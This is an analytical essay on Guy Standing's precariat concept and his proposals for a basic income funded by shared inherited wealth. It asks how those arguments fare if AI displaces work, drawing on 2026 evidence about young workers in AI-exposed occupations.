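# Guy Standing's Basic Income and Inherited Wealth Proposals When AI Displaces Work

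## What is the precariat, and what does Guy Standing propose for it?

The precariat is the British economist Guy Standing's name for people who depend on insecure work, have unpredictable incomes, and are losing rights that other citizens keep. The word combines "precarious" and "proletariat". French sociologists used it in the 1980s for temporary and seasonal workers, and Standing (2011) gave it a much wider meaning in *The Precariat*. He wants the state to pay everyone, not only the precariat, an unconditional basic income, which he justifies as each person's share of the wealth that earlier generations left behind.

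Standing, a labour economist, worked from 1975 to 2006 at the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour standards, and directed its Socio-Economic Security Programme, according to Truthout's *Guy Standing on an Economy That Works for Everyone*. In 1986 he co-founded the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), which promotes debate about basic income, and he is still its co-president. He holds a research post at SOAS University of London, and *The Precariat* has appeared in 24 languages, according to the LSE Students' Union's *The Precariat and the Commons*, a notice for a lecture in November 2026. His later books include *A Precariat Charter* (2014), *The Corruption of Capitalism* (2016), *Basic Income* (2017), *Plunder of the Commons* (2019) and *Human Capital* (2026), according to Guy Standing's *Recent Publications*.

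Standing based his case on globalisation, flexible labour markets and the rising income of property owners. These trends make work less secure but leave most people in work of some kind. Would his two remedies still be adequate if AI systems took over that work?

### Three tests

Standing defines the precariat by three tests taken together, which he restated in *The precariat election* (Standing, 2026) after Britain's local elections in May. Insecure work alone does not put someone in the precariat. A consultant who moves between three-month contracts has no long-term employer, but she earns well and may prefer to live that way, so Standing puts people like her in a separate group, the "proficians".

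One test is the kind of work people do. People in the precariat take temporary contracts, agency shifts, tasks from an app, or zero-hours contracts, under which the employer need not offer any hours. They also put a lot of unpaid effort into applying for jobs, retraining and waiting for a call, which Standing calls "work-for-labour." He gives more weight to the fact that these jobs do not add up to an occupation, so a person has no story to tell about where her working life is going. Many also have more schooling than their jobs require, which Standing thinks has not been true of any earlier mass working class.

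Standing's income test covers everything a person lives on, which he divides into six sources: wages, goods people make or grow for themselves, help from family and neighbours, employers' benefits such as sick pay and pensions, state benefits, and returns on savings. A salaried employee can draw on most of them. The precariat has little except wages, which are low and volatile. Two people who earn the same this month may therefore be in very different positions, because one has other support and the other relies on a loan.

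Standing's remaining test, which he ranks as the most important, is the loss of citizens' rights. In the 2011 book he borrowed the word "denizen", meaning a resident with fewer rights than a citizen, for people who lack some of their civil, cultural, social, economic or political rights. A claimant who cannot afford to challenge an official's decision to stop their benefit has in practice lost a civil right, even if the law still grants it. The Latin root of "precarious" means to obtain by prayer, and Standing describes the precariat as supplicants who depend on the discretion of landlords, employers and officials.

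Nobody knows how many people meet all three tests, and Standing conceded in 2011 that labour statistics allow no estimate, so it is unclear whether the class is growing. *The Economist* reported that the global precariat had not grown since 2011. In Social Europe's *Rescuing the concept of precarity* (2021), Standing replied that such findings are based only on employment contracts, so a worker with a permanent zero-hours contract counts as secure even if she earns nothing next week. He cited official figures showing that the number of people on zero-hours contracts in the UK rose fivefold between 2007 and 2020, and a finding by the Resolution Foundation, a British think tank, that more than 80 per cent of low-paid people in steady jobs had insecure pay in 2018. These figures are good evidence that contracts hide insecurity, but much weaker evidence that the precariat is a class, because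 they cover only one country and do not measure rights.

A made-up example, based on the sequence of one in the 2011 book, shows how the tests fit together. A woman packs parcels for £300 a week, and each Friday an agency decides whether to renew her contract. Her rent and spending are based on that wage, and she has almost no savings. She works the first week of the month, and on the Friday the agency lets the contract lapse. In the second week she applies for jobs and pays her own fare to an interview. She does not claim benefits yet; Standing observes that people in temporary jobs usually put this off until they are in trouble. In the third week she claims, learns that the money will take several weeks to come, pays half the rent and borrows from her sister. In the fourth she has to attend appointments to keep her claim open, and an official may stop it if she is late. She has earned £300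 for the month, although looking for work and claiming benefits kept her busy after the job ended.

### From the post-war bargain to rentier capitalism

Standing begins his account of how the precariat arose with an earlier bargain between employers and workers. For about thirty years after the Second World War, employers in rich countries kept control of the workplace, and in return wages rose with productivity. Standing's (2018) essay *The Precariat*, which shares its main title with his book, uses the Treaty of Detroit, the 1950 pact between General Motors and the United Auto Workers union, as the emblem of this bargain. But he calls the period "stultifying and sexist". Pensions, sick pay and unemployment insurance went to people in stable full-time jobs, mostly men, and to their dependants.

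The bargain depended on rich countries trading manufactured goods mainly with one another, at similar labour costs. In *Rentier Capitalism, the Precariat and Basic Income for China*, Standing writes that the model went into crisis in the 1970s, when newly industrialising countries, mostly in south-east Asia, began to export the same goods with far cheaper labour. Governments responded in the 1980s by making labour markets more flexible, which let employers cut wages faster, dismiss people more cheaply and move staff between tasks at will. Standing wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Meet the precariat, the new global class fuelling the rise of populism* (2016) that China and other emerging economies meanwhile added some two billion workers to the world's labour supply, most of them used to earning a fiftieth of what workers in rich countries earned.

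His case study is Prato, a textile city near Florence, where thirty-eight Chinese workers arrived in 1989. By 2008 the city had 4,200 registered Chinese firms and 45,000 Chinese workers. The Chinese firms undercut Italian ones, which employed 20,000 people in 2010, 11,000 fewer than ten years before, and had moved many of their remaining staff from regular jobs to precarious ones. Both groups of workers ended up insecure, with the migrants under threat of police raids and the Italians scrambling for short-term work.

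Standing insists that politicians chose much of this. The spread of insecure labour, he wrote in 2011, "was not technologically determined".

Standing argues that from the 1990s the free-market phase gave way to rentier capitalism, an economy in which a growing share of income goes to the owners of physical, financial and intellectual property. Rent here means income from owning something scarce or legally protected, beyond what it takes to bring the thing into use. For example, a field beside a new railway station earns its owner more even though the owner has done nothing to it. Standing (2016) points out in *The Five Lies Of Rentier Capitalism* that a patent gives its holder a monopoly income for 20 years and that copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death. He also counts as rent the 20 to 30 per cent that platforms take from each transaction when they match drivers or cleaners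 with customers.

Standing sees the World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement of the mid-1990s as the turning point, because it extended American-style intellectual property rules to most of the world. Inventors filed fewer than one million patents worldwide in 1994 and more than three million in 2016. Filings are a rough guide, since many patents never earn anything, but Standing adds that licensing income from patents grew sevenfold over roughly the same period.

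Standing argues that the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, fell over these decades. The rest, the capital share, goes to owners. He also makes the stronger claim that rent is a growing part of what owners receive, and his choice of remedy depends on this claim because he proposes to pay for that remedy out of rent. A falling labour share alone would not prove the stronger claim, since owners might gain because machines do more of the work in competitive industries without monopolies.

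### The poverty trap and the precarity trap

Governments also changed how they help people without work. Under the older system of social insurance, workers paid contributions and could claim benefits when they lost a job. People who move in and out of short contracts often lack the record they need to claim. In the United States, 57 per cent of the unemployed did not qualify for unemployment benefits in 2010. People on short contracts increasingly depend on means-tested benefits, which the state pays only to people whose income falls below a limit and reduces as they earn more.

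That reduction works like a tax. Once the parcel packer's claim is approved, she receives £240 a week in benefits, including help with the rent. An official then offers her a job at her old wage of £300. If her benefits stop when she starts, a full week's work leaves her only £60 better off, so she keeps 20 pence of each pound she earns. This is known as the poverty trap. In several publications, Standing has put the effective tax rate on the low-paid jobs that claimants are likely to get at over 80 per cent, and sometimes over 100. He used the 20-pence figure in *The 14th Kilbrandon Lecture (University of Strathclyde, 23 November 2016)* (Standing, 2017), on the day the government announced that it would cut the withdrawal rate of Universal Credit, Britain's main means-tested benefit, by two pence in the pound. The exact rate depends on the year's rules and on which benefits a person claims,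 so 80 per cent is best read as a bad but common case in 2016.

The precarity trap comes from delays in restarting benefits. In the lecture's example, the job is on the other side of Glasgow and lasts three weeks, and the woman gains £180 from it. Reed in Partnership, a firm that helps unemployed people into jobs, found in 2010 that getting a job cost a person £146 on average, for things such as clothes, travel and child care, and that the first month in it cost another £128. On those figures, taking the job leaves her £94 worse off. When it ends she has to claim benefits again, and if they take only two weeks to restart, she loses another £480. A sensible person would turn the job down, and may then be penalised for it.

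Ten years on, British ministers accept much of the diagnosis. In November 2026 the government backed a review by Alan Milburn, *From a Welfare State to a Working State*, which found that the benefits system discourages progress and does not suit people whose circumstances fluctuate. In *A Working State Needs a Basic Income*, an opinion piece for BIEN, Lee (2026) objects that Milburn's proposal for young people keeps the means test and only lets them earn a certain amount before payments start to fall. The trap would remain but begin at a higher wage.

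### The two remedies

Standing's first remedy is a basic income, a regular cash payment to every legal resident as an individual, with no means test and no conditions. In *The ethical and economic case for Basic Income* (2025), Standing stresses that the payment would be modest, that children would get a smaller amount through their mother or whoever stands in for her, and that the state could not withdraw it as a person's earnings rose. In his 2011 book, he also proposed a waiting period for migrants, extra money for people with disabilities, and monthly payments rather than a lump sum, which people might spend unwisely. He suggested that an independent body could set the level and raise it in recessions.

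Such a payment removes both traps if it is large enough. The parcel packer would keep her basic income when she took the three-week job, and would pay ordinary tax on the wage. If that tax were 30 per cent, she would keep £630 of her £900, compared with £180 under the means test, and she would have nothing to reclaim afterwards. This assumes that the basic income replaces her entire £240 a week. A modest one probably would not cover the rent, and any housing support that stayed means-tested would still shrink as she earned.

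Standing's other remedy is a right to share in socially inherited wealth, meaning the land, natural resources, institutions and knowledge that earlier generations passed on. He takes the idea from Thomas Paine, who wrote in *Agrarian Justice* in the 1790s that the earth was originally common property and that anyone who cultivates a piece of it owes the community "a ground rent". Standing extends this from land to every kind of property, including ideas. He concludes that everyone should have an equal share, because society's wealth comes mostly from people now dead and nobody can work out whose ancestors contributed how much. He also argues that if the law lets some people inherit private fortunes they did nothing to earn, everyone should inherit a little of the public wealth.

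If a basic income is a common dividend paid from socially inherited wealth, people's right to a share is enough to justify paying it to everyone without conditions. Welfare is paid to people because they are in need, so the state can reasonably ask whether they are and whether they are trying to find work. A shareholder collects her dividend without answering such questions, whether or not she has a job. Standing uses this argument against the complaint that a basic income gives people something for nothing.

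Standing would finance the basic income through levies on income from land, patents, natural resources and personal data. He regards this income as coming partly from things that belong to everyone, so the state may claim some of it back. The levies would go into a public investment fund, which he calls a Commons Fund, and the fund would pay equal dividends out of its returns. He accepts that building up the fund may take time, and he has named other sources of money, including the subsidies that governments now give to companies.

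The two halves of the argument are in slight tension. People in the precariat need enough to live on, especially in the worst months. But the fund's returns limit the size of the dividend, and a fair share of inherited wealth is not guaranteed to cover that need.

Other people have proposed a basic income for very different reasons. In the World Economic Forum's *The precariat, populism and robots* (2016), Standing noted that many supporters on the libertarian right wanted it as a cover for dismantling the welfare state, with the government handing out cash and people buying their own health care and schooling. Standing himself wants a basic income to absorb many existing cash benefits, and he has written of gradually dismantling the old welfare system. But he wrote in 2018 that a basic income would still need "a rich array of public and social services" beside it, as well as supplements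 for people with special needs.

Standing said in the 2018 essay, in the talk for China and again in 2025 that a basic income is no panacea. He also thinks people need a collective voice as well as cash. He and his colleagues gave a basic income to 6,000 people in a pilot in Indian villages, where some communities also had an organisation to represent the recipients. He reported that every group of villages gained, and that those with an organisation gained more in some respects.

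## Does the argument still hold if AI is the cause of insecurity?

Most of the argument holds, because Standing did not build his case on job losses. In his December 2016 article for the World Economic Forum, he gave five justifications for a basic income, and protection against robots came fifth, after social justice, freedom, security and the ecological value of unpaid work. He thought the evidence that machines were about to cause mass unemployment was "mixed", but he called a basic income "a sensible precaution" in case robots and AI did displace people on a huge scale. He was more confident that new technology was making it easier for companies to redesign and relocate jobs, and he wanted governments to deal with that first. Since the funding for a basic income might take time to build up, governments would have to start early for the precaution to be useful.

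Robots have remained a secondary argument for basic income in Standing's later work. LSE's *Basic Income* (2017), a notice for a talk on his book of that name, presents the payment as recognition that everyone plays a part in generating wealth. In *Basic Income as Common Dividends*, Standing (2019) described eight "modern giants" that a basic income would help to fight, echoing the five that William Beveridge named in his 1942 plan for Britain's welfare state. Ertegun House's *Basic Income* lists "advancing robots" among the eight, along with inequality, debt, stress and extinction. But Standing wrote in his 2019 report that the primary justifications were "ethical or moral". In *The Advancing Robots*, Brotherdale-Smith (2019) thought automation was a key reason why basic income had reached mainstream politics. He gave the example of Andrew Yang, who was then running for US president on the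 threat from robots and proposing a payment he called the Freedom Dividend. Standing expected a milder effect than Yang did, and said in Deutsche Telekom's *Video interview with Guy Standing* that there would be "plenty of work", but badly paid.

Neither the outline of Standing's March 2025 lecture nor the LSE Students' Union notice for his talk on 12 November 2026 mentions AI. His website lists an article, "Basic income as a right to shared wealth", published six days after that talk in *The Humanist Review of AI*, a Microsoft magazine.

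### The inheritance argument, from farmland to training data

Standing's moral argument in *Why a basic income* begins with Thomas Paine's claim, in *Agrarian Justice*, that the earth was once common property. Paine argued that farmers made land far more productive and deserve to own the improvement. But nobody can separate the improvement from the land, so private ownership came to cover both, and people without land lost a share they had been born with.

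Paine wanted landowners to compensate for that loss. He proposed a 10 per cent tax on estates when the owner died, which would fund £15 for everyone at the age of 21 and £10 a year for everyone over 50. Rich and poor would get the same because the money was a debt owed to them regardless of need. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* counts this "tax on heritage" as an early version of a guaranteed income, although Paine would have paid people nothing between 21 and 50. He also extended his argument to wealth other than land. Because a person alone on an island could never build up a fortune, he argued, anyone who does build one owes part of it to the society that made it possible.

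Standing makes that extra step the centre of the argument. His version runs roughly like this:

1. Much of today's wealth comes from things that no living person made, such as land, minerals, institutions and knowledge.
2. Since no living person made them, nobody alive has a better claim to them than anyone else.
3. The law nevertheless lets some people own these things, or own products built on them, and collect rent.
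4. Everyone is therefore due an equal share of that rent, on top of whatever they earn.

None of these steps is about work, so they hold whether everyone has a job for life or AI takes the jobs away.

AI systems also fit the first step unusually well. A drug company relies on two centuries of chemistry only indirectly, and its own trials account for much of what it sells, whereas a language model gets its abilities directly from the enormous quantities of writing it is trained on, including Wikipedia, which volunteers wrote. The AI Pledge for Humanity, a public call for an AI dividend, makes this argument and adds that AI depends on discoveries that came out of public universities and government grants. Canadian public money, for example, supported Geoffrey Hinton's research on neural networks for years before technology companies wanted it. Lent, in *You Are Owed a Dividend*, goes further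 back and includes electricity and the internet. He borrows Standing's term "social dividend" for the payment.

The argument is awkward to use against displacement because the dividend people are due depends on how much rent the owners collect, not on how much anyone has lost. If AI made its owners rich without eliminating any jobs, everyone would be due a large dividend. But people would be due almost nothing when they most needed it if AI destroyed millions of jobs in an industry so competitive that nobody made more than an ordinary profit.

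Some recent proposals instead justify payments by what workers lose to AI. Alex Bores, a candidate for the US Congress, has announced an AI dividend that would work as an insurance policy for workers who lose their jobs to AI, according to Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*. *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation* (Mureithi, 2026) describes an "automation dividend" funded by taxing part of AI's productivity gains to support the workers it affects. Both are called dividends, but they compensate workers for a loss, so a government could fairly ask whether AI caused the claimant to lose her job. Standing's argument doesn't depend on the answer, but under it a displaced translator is entitled to no more than her former employer is.

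### Investors and engineers

One objection is that old text generates no income by itself. Engineers designed the models, investors paid for the chips, and private companies did some of the most important research. Google researchers, for example, published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. If these contributors added most of the value, the public's share might be tiny.

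Part of the reply is that the levy would fall on rent, the income left after covering the costs of bringing AI into use. Those costs include salaries and the ordinary return that investors need before they will risk their money, so the dispute is only about the income beyond them. Capita's *The New Commons* compares AI with oil. Companies profit from pumping oil in Alaska or Alberta, but most people accept that the oil belongs to the public and that residents should receive some of the money, without denying that the drilling engineers contributed.

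The remainder is harder to divide than either side admits. Suppose an AI company has £100 million left after paying all its costs, including that ordinary return. The £100 million would disappear without the public's writing, and it would also disappear without the company. Each side can truthfully say that the whole sum depends on its contribution, so crediting each with the value it "added" would mean dividing up £200 million when there is only £100 million.

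The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for such cases in 1953. Each party gets the average of what it would add on joining, taken over every order in which the parties could join one at a time. With one company and the public, whichever joins last adds £100 million and the other adds nothing, so each gets £50 million. If a second company could have built an equally good model from the same writing, and the total stays at £100 million, a company adds something only when it joins after the public and before its rival. That happens in one of the six possible orders, so each company gets about £17 million and the public gets about £67 million. Under this rule, the easier it is to replace any particular AI company, the larger the public's share.

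These figures are only illustrative. They treat the public as a single party that could have withheld its writing, which it never had the chance to do. Still, the reasoning supports an equal payment to everybody much better than it supports a royalty for each author. If the rule treated each writer separately, a single blogger's share would be almost nothing, because the model would be nearly as good without her.

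### Knowledge that nobody uses up

The comparison with oil has a weakness. A barrel of oil can be burned only once, but Shakespeare's plays are non-rival, meaning that a company can train a model on them and leave as much for everyone else. Paine's landless labourer lost the use of land that was fenced off, whereas readers seem to lose nothing when a company trains a model on the plays, so it is unclear what anyone owes them.

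This objection challenges Standing's second step. If nobody has a better claim than anyone else to old knowledge, it may follow only that everyone is free to use it. A physics teacher, for example, does not owe the public a fee for using Newton's work. The public may also already be receiving its inheritance as cheap, useful software. The economist Tyler Cowen, in The Humanist Review (2026), points to gains from AI, such as free time and better services, that make people wealthier without appearing in headline economic figures.

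Standing can answer that his claim concerns benefit, whereas Paine's concerned loss. But a right to benefit from inherited knowledge does not by itself show that people are due more than free access to it, so Standing also needs his account of rent. The old knowledge stays open to all, but patents, copyright, trade secrets and the cost of chips keep competitors out of the market for products that companies build on it, and customers pay extra for access to those products. He wrote in 2016 that intellectual property rewards owners too much for ideas that often came from generations of thinkers or from publicly funded research.

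Displaced workers have also lost something, even though nobody used up any knowledge. A translator spends ten years learning to translate between Polish and English. Her skill is inherited knowledge, and it earned her a living because few people had it. Once a cheap AI system translates as well as she does, she knows as much Polish as before but can hardly earn money from it. Her loss is real, but competition has always caused losses like it, as when the printing press displaced copyists. Because the loss falls on translators in particular, it is a stronger argument for compensating them than for paying everyone the same amount.

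The reply about rent is the stronger one, and I think most defenders of the dividend would agree, but it limits what they can ask for. Standing's claim applies where law or scarcity lets AI companies charge well above cost. If competition pushes prices down to cost, users get the gain directly and there is little rent to share. Philippe Aghion, another economist in the same issue of The Humanist Review, thinks AI may help newcomers break in or may strengthen the firms that already dominate.

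### Which country's residents?

Standing proposes paying a basic income to every legal resident of a country. This makes reasonable sense for land, because people who live in Britain share its ground, courts and roads. It makes less sense for knowledge, because the writing that AI companies use came from all over the world, much of it from people now dead.

So far the main American proposals would pay Americans. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the United States to take a 50 per cent stake in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and pay Americans dividends from the returns, according to Equal Right's *How an AI Commons Fund can deliver UBI for All*. OpenAI has suggested a public wealth fund that would give Americans an automatic stake in AI companies, as the Collective Intelligence Project notes.

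Many of the exposed workers live outside the United States. Mureithi names Kenya, India, Nigeria and the Philippines, which all have large workforces in outsourced customer service and data work. If a British bank replaces an outsourced call centre in Nairobi with an AI system rented from a company in California, Kenya loses the wages, the bank's savings stay in Britain, and the rent goes to the United States. A dividend for American residents would pay the Kenyan workers nothing, although English-speaking Kenyans may have written some of the text used to train the system.

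One practical reply is that only governments can reliably levy taxes and send out payments, and they do so for the people within their borders. That explains why schemes start within one country, but it gives Americans no better right to the money. A government could also levy the charge where customers use the AI system, wherever the company is based. Kenya would then collect something on AI that Kenyans buy, but still nothing from the bank's contract, because the customer is British.

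Another reply is to accept the conclusion and pay everyone in the world. Writing for the Windfall Trust, Yelizarova argues for a global dividend system in *The Missing Institution*, and Equal Right sees the Sanders plan as a first step towards something bigger. Voters in rich countries may resist, because a fund that could pay each American $1,000 a year could pay each person in the world only about $40. That would still matter to a poor household in Nigeria, but no existing body has the power to collect the money.

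A defender of national dividends could argue that residents have a special claim on the part of the inheritance that depends on their own land and institutions, including the courts that enforce a patent, while the part that comes from human knowledge belongs to everyone. This position is sensible and compatible with Standing's references to legal residents, but nobody knows how to divide an AI company's rent between the two parts. This is the most damaging objection to the inheritance argument. It predates AI, but AI makes it worse by putting the owners and the people they displace in different countries.

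### Security when the wages do not come back

Standing's case for security does not depend on what causes the insecurity. He argued in 2016 that people with basic security have more "mental bandwidth" for long-term decisions and are more tolerant and cooperative. A woman who cannot pay next month's rent faces the same difficulty whether she lost her shifts because of an agency or a computer program.

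Standing had in mind people whose wages rise and fall, and a small regular payment is good at smoothing out their income. For example, a woman who packs parcels for £300 a week, but gets work in only half the weeks of the year, averages £150 a week and earns nothing in the weeks without work. Leaving aside taxes and other benefits, a basic income of £100 a week would raise her average to £250 and her income in the worst weeks to £100.

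Then a warehouse robot takes over the packing, and no other employer wants her. Her income is now £100 every week, which is perfectly predictable but £50 less than she averaged before she received a basic income. The basic income protected her against uncertainty, but it does much less to protect her against the permanent loss of her wage.

*Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as writing that governments will probably need "long-term income support for a significant fraction of the labor force" if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. Amodei mentions a universal basic income as one way to provide this support. Paying only a fraction of the workforce could give each recipient far more than paying everyone, but it would bring back the tests that Standing wants to abolish.

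Lasting displacement also provides a good economic reason to spread purchasing power. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, reports the writer Martin Ford's argument that if jobs stop putting money in consumers' hands, something else will have to, or businesses will run out of customers. But means-tested benefits would also spread purchasing power, so this argument doesn't specifically support an unconditional payment.

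Joanna Bryson, who teaches the politics of AI at the Hertie School in Berlin, doubts that cash can replace what a job provides. In evidence to members of the British Parliament, quoted in *Basic Income Is Posthumanist* (Bryson, 2025), she called employment "a form of security" that binds a local community together. People who pay for our skills depend on us, and she thinks this makes us safer. A basic income provides money without making other people depend on the recipient in the same way.

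Standing has a partial answer, because he wants a basic income to reward care, voluntary work and community work. A father looking after a disabled son has somebody who depends on him. Precarious jobs also offer little of the security Bryson describes, since an agency can replace a parcel packer at any time. Bryson's objection applies more strongly to the salariat, Standing's name for employees with steady salaries and good benefits. An accountant who loses a twenty-year job to an AI system loses her salary and the colleagues and clients who relied on her. Standing said less about such employees in his case for a basic income, because he assumed that they were already secure.

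### The poverty trap when jobs are scarce

AI most weakens the argument about work incentives, that people would take more low-paid jobs if a basic income ended the poverty trap. In the example of the three-week job, the basic income left the parcel packer £450 better off than the means test did. If she gets four such offers a year, the reform is worth £1,800 a year to her. If she gets one offer in four years, it is worth about £110 a year. The trap then rarely affects her, though it is just as unfair as before.

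The argument could become stronger for a while. If companies that are trying out AI systems stop hiring permanent staff and instead hire people for a few weeks at a time, workers would move on and off benefits more often. Each move exposes them to the delays of the precarity trap, which an unconditional payment removes. The incentive argument may therefore apply well to a slow transition with intermittent work, and it weakens only if that work disappears.

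Beyond that point, it is not obvious that a government should encourage work at all. Korinek and Juelfs (2022) modelled an economy in which machines become ever better substitutes for people and wages fall. They asked how a planner seeking the greatest total wellbeing would divide work and income. The planner would phase out work gradually, starting with the people who produce least and enjoy their jobs least. A benefits system that pushes those same people into jobs does nearly the opposite.

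The two economists make an exception: policy should encourage work if it has benefits that individual workers do not take into account, such as social connections or political stability. Even then, they suspect that society would do better in the long run to provide those benefits in other ways. Their result depends on the planner being able to share out the machines' income, which no government has yet managed.

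The most common objection to basic income, that people will stop working, also becomes weaker. If a robot can pack parcels as cheaply as a person, the economy loses very little when the packer stays at home. Standing had less need than most supporters to answer this objection anyway, since he wrote in 2016 that treating the payment as a matter of justice "sidesteps" the dispute about labour supply. His evidence would also need to be re-examined. He says that people in basic income pilots did more paid work and more of other kinds of work, but the paid work could rise only because employers were hiring.

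Unpaid work, such as caring for children and old people, does not depend on vacancies, and displaced workers may have more time for it. In a world with few jobs, Standing's ecological argument, which he built on the value of such work, would be more relevant than the argument about the poverty trap.

### AI or neoliberal labour markets?

Standing does not separate AI from free-market, or neoliberal, labour policy as cleanly as this report has so far. In the 2016 article he complained that the "silicon revolution" was sending more income to the people who own the robots, and he listed intellectual property among the assets on which society has a claim. In *Mitja Stefancic interviews Guy Standing*, he said that rentier capitalism, globalisation and the electronics revolution together form the background to his books. In its summary of *Battling Eight Giants* (2020), which appears in Citizen's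 Income Trust's *Guy Standing has written a new book, Battling Eight Giants*, the publisher blames automation for forcing millions into precarity.

Mostly the same people gain whether insecurity comes from agency work or from AI. A company that replaces a salaried clerk with an agency worker or a software licence pays less in wages. In both cases the saving goes first to owners, and Standing would claim a share of it for everyone.

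Standing is too quick, though, to treat owning robots as a source of rent. A robot costs money to build, and a return that covers the cost is ordinary profit. On a £20 taxi fare, a platform might take £5 and the driver £15. If the car drives itself, the platform gets the whole £20 but has to pay for the car, the electricity and the repairs. Only what it earns beyond those costs and an ordinary profit is rent, and that might be more than £5 or less. One of the levies he proposed in 2016 would fall on the cut that platforms take from workers' transactions. A driverless taxi ride involves no such transaction, so a government would have to rewrite the levy to reach the same company.

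The cause matters much more for remedies. If political choices made work insecure, as Standing insisted in 2011, a government could make some of it secure again, for example by banning zero-hours contracts or strengthening unions. These measures help a parcel packer whose employer needs her but takes advantage of her weak position. If a robot packs parcels for a tenth of her wage, a stronger contract may delay her dismissal, but it also gives the company a reason not to hire the next person.

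Standing saw that the two causes can reinforce each other. In 2016 he predicted that Donald Trump's plans to stop companies moving work abroad would raise production costs and so speed up automation, and that angry workers might then turn on the robots instead of on migrants. A basic income could also speed up automation. Cheap, insecure labour gives companies less reason to buy machines. If the packer can afford to refuse a bad job, the agency may have to offer £400 a week, and at that wage the robot may be worth buying. Standing would welcome part of this, since he looks forward to machines taking over onerous work. But the packer would then have to live on a payment that he intended to be modest, partly because he expected her to keep earning.

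## How far has AI displaced work, and how fast?

So far AI has displaced only a small share of all work. But young Americans trying to enter certain occupations are finding far fewer openings, and the gap was still widening in mid-2026. It matters for Standing's remedies which of these facts better predicts the next few years, because a modest payment makes up for irregular wages much better than for lost wages.

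### Speed, size, permanence and who is hit

Displacement means the loss of paid tasks, jobs or hiring because AI systems do the work. Writers often fail to distinguish how quickly work disappears, how much of it disappears, who loses it, and whether they find other work. If a bank closes a call centre of 200 people overnight, the loss is fast but small, and in a city with plenty of vacancies most of the staff may have new jobs within months. If every law firm in a country stops taking trainees, nobody is dismissed, but thousands of people can no longer enter the profession, and the trainee jobs may never return.

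These differences affect what a basic income would have to do. If work disappears slowly, a government has time to build up a Commons Fund before many people depend on it. Permanent losses require payments that last for decades, while a year of unemployment insurance might be enough for temporary ones. An equal payment to everyone works better when losses are spread thinly than when they are concentrated.

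Three made-up cases, which are not forecasts, make it easier to compare the evidence. In the gradual case, an economy loses a tenth of its paid work over twenty years, and in the abrupt case it loses a tenth within two. Under full automation, AI and machines can do all essential work, so wages stop being most people's main income.

The United States has roughly 160 million jobs, so a tenth is 16 million. The gradual path would remove about 67,000 a month and the abrupt path about 670,000. Nothing in today's labour figures resembles full automation, but the gradual path could be under way for years before anybody was sure of it, because American employers lay off more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month and hire even more in a good one. The abrupt path would be obvious within a few months.

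### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, a sample of 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using an earlier team's GPT-4 ratings of how far language models could take over each occupation's tasks.

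They found no widespread displacement. Employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent even in the occupations most exposed to AI.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment has fallen by about 11 per cent since 2022 in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and risen by about 10 per cent in the other three. If the exposed jobs had grown like the rest, there would now be about 110 for every 100 in 2022, instead of about 89. That is a shortfall of about 19 per cent, up from 15 per cent in the data for July 2025. Experienced workers have no comparable gap.

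The 19 per cent measures the employment gap between exposed and other occupations, not the number of people without work. If a graduate who would have become a junior programmer takes a job as a nursing assistant instead, she lowers employment in exposed occupations and raises it in the others, so the gap widens from both sides even though she has a job. Total employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2 per cent, although it grew in every older group.

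Employers opened the gap mostly by hiring less. After 2022, young workers in the most exposed occupations became less likely to leave their jobs, as did other young workers, but firms cut hiring more in the exposed occupations. Exposed workers with degrees in California may be an exception. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention a study by Hyman and others that found signs of more layoffs among them.

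The study also used data on what people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI system, to do. Young workers lost ground in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude. Where people mostly use it to help with their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. One possible reason is that AI is better at replacing knowledge that people can write down, which is most of what a new graduate brings, than know-how that comes with practice.

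Critics objected as soon as the first version came out in August 2025, Fortune (2026) reports. I think their best objection, which the authors also raise, is that exposed jobs tend to be graduate jobs, so a weak market for graduates, whatever the cause, could produce the same pattern. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. The difference halved to about 9 points when the authors compared occupations with similar shares of graduates. When they also allowed for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points, which is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

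This test may be too strict. AI is good at the things people learn at university, so removing the effect of education may remove part of the effect of AI. The paper also reports a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree.

Another objection is that exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. According to the paper, exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, so the later fall was not just a correction. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. A harder problem is that the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP sample, which overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. The paper presents its findings as descriptive and does not claim that AI caused them. Nobody can yet say how much of the gap AI explains, but it probably explains some,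 because neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously hurt young workers most in the occupations where people hand tasks over to AI.

Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, the total would be small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and a little over half of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. A shortfall of 21 jobs for every 100 in those two groups at the start comes to a little over 1 per cent of all jobs in the sample, over more than three and a half years. The gradual path would have removed about 1.8 per cent in that time. But the gradual path doesn't specify who loses, and here nearly the whole loss would fall on people at the start of their working lives.

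It is too early to know whether the loss is permanent. A graduate who starts her career two years late may catch up. Firms that stop training beginners will eventually run short of the experienced people whom AI seems to help, and may have to start hiring beginners again. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a dashboard that tracks the payroll figures every month, so a reversal would show up there fairly soon.

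### Unemployment and hiring

The national figures also rule out anything like the abrupt path so far. American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, though economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to The Daily News' *US loses 6,000 jobs but unemployment falls* (2026). Yet the unemployment rate dipped to 4 per cent, the lowest since January 2025.

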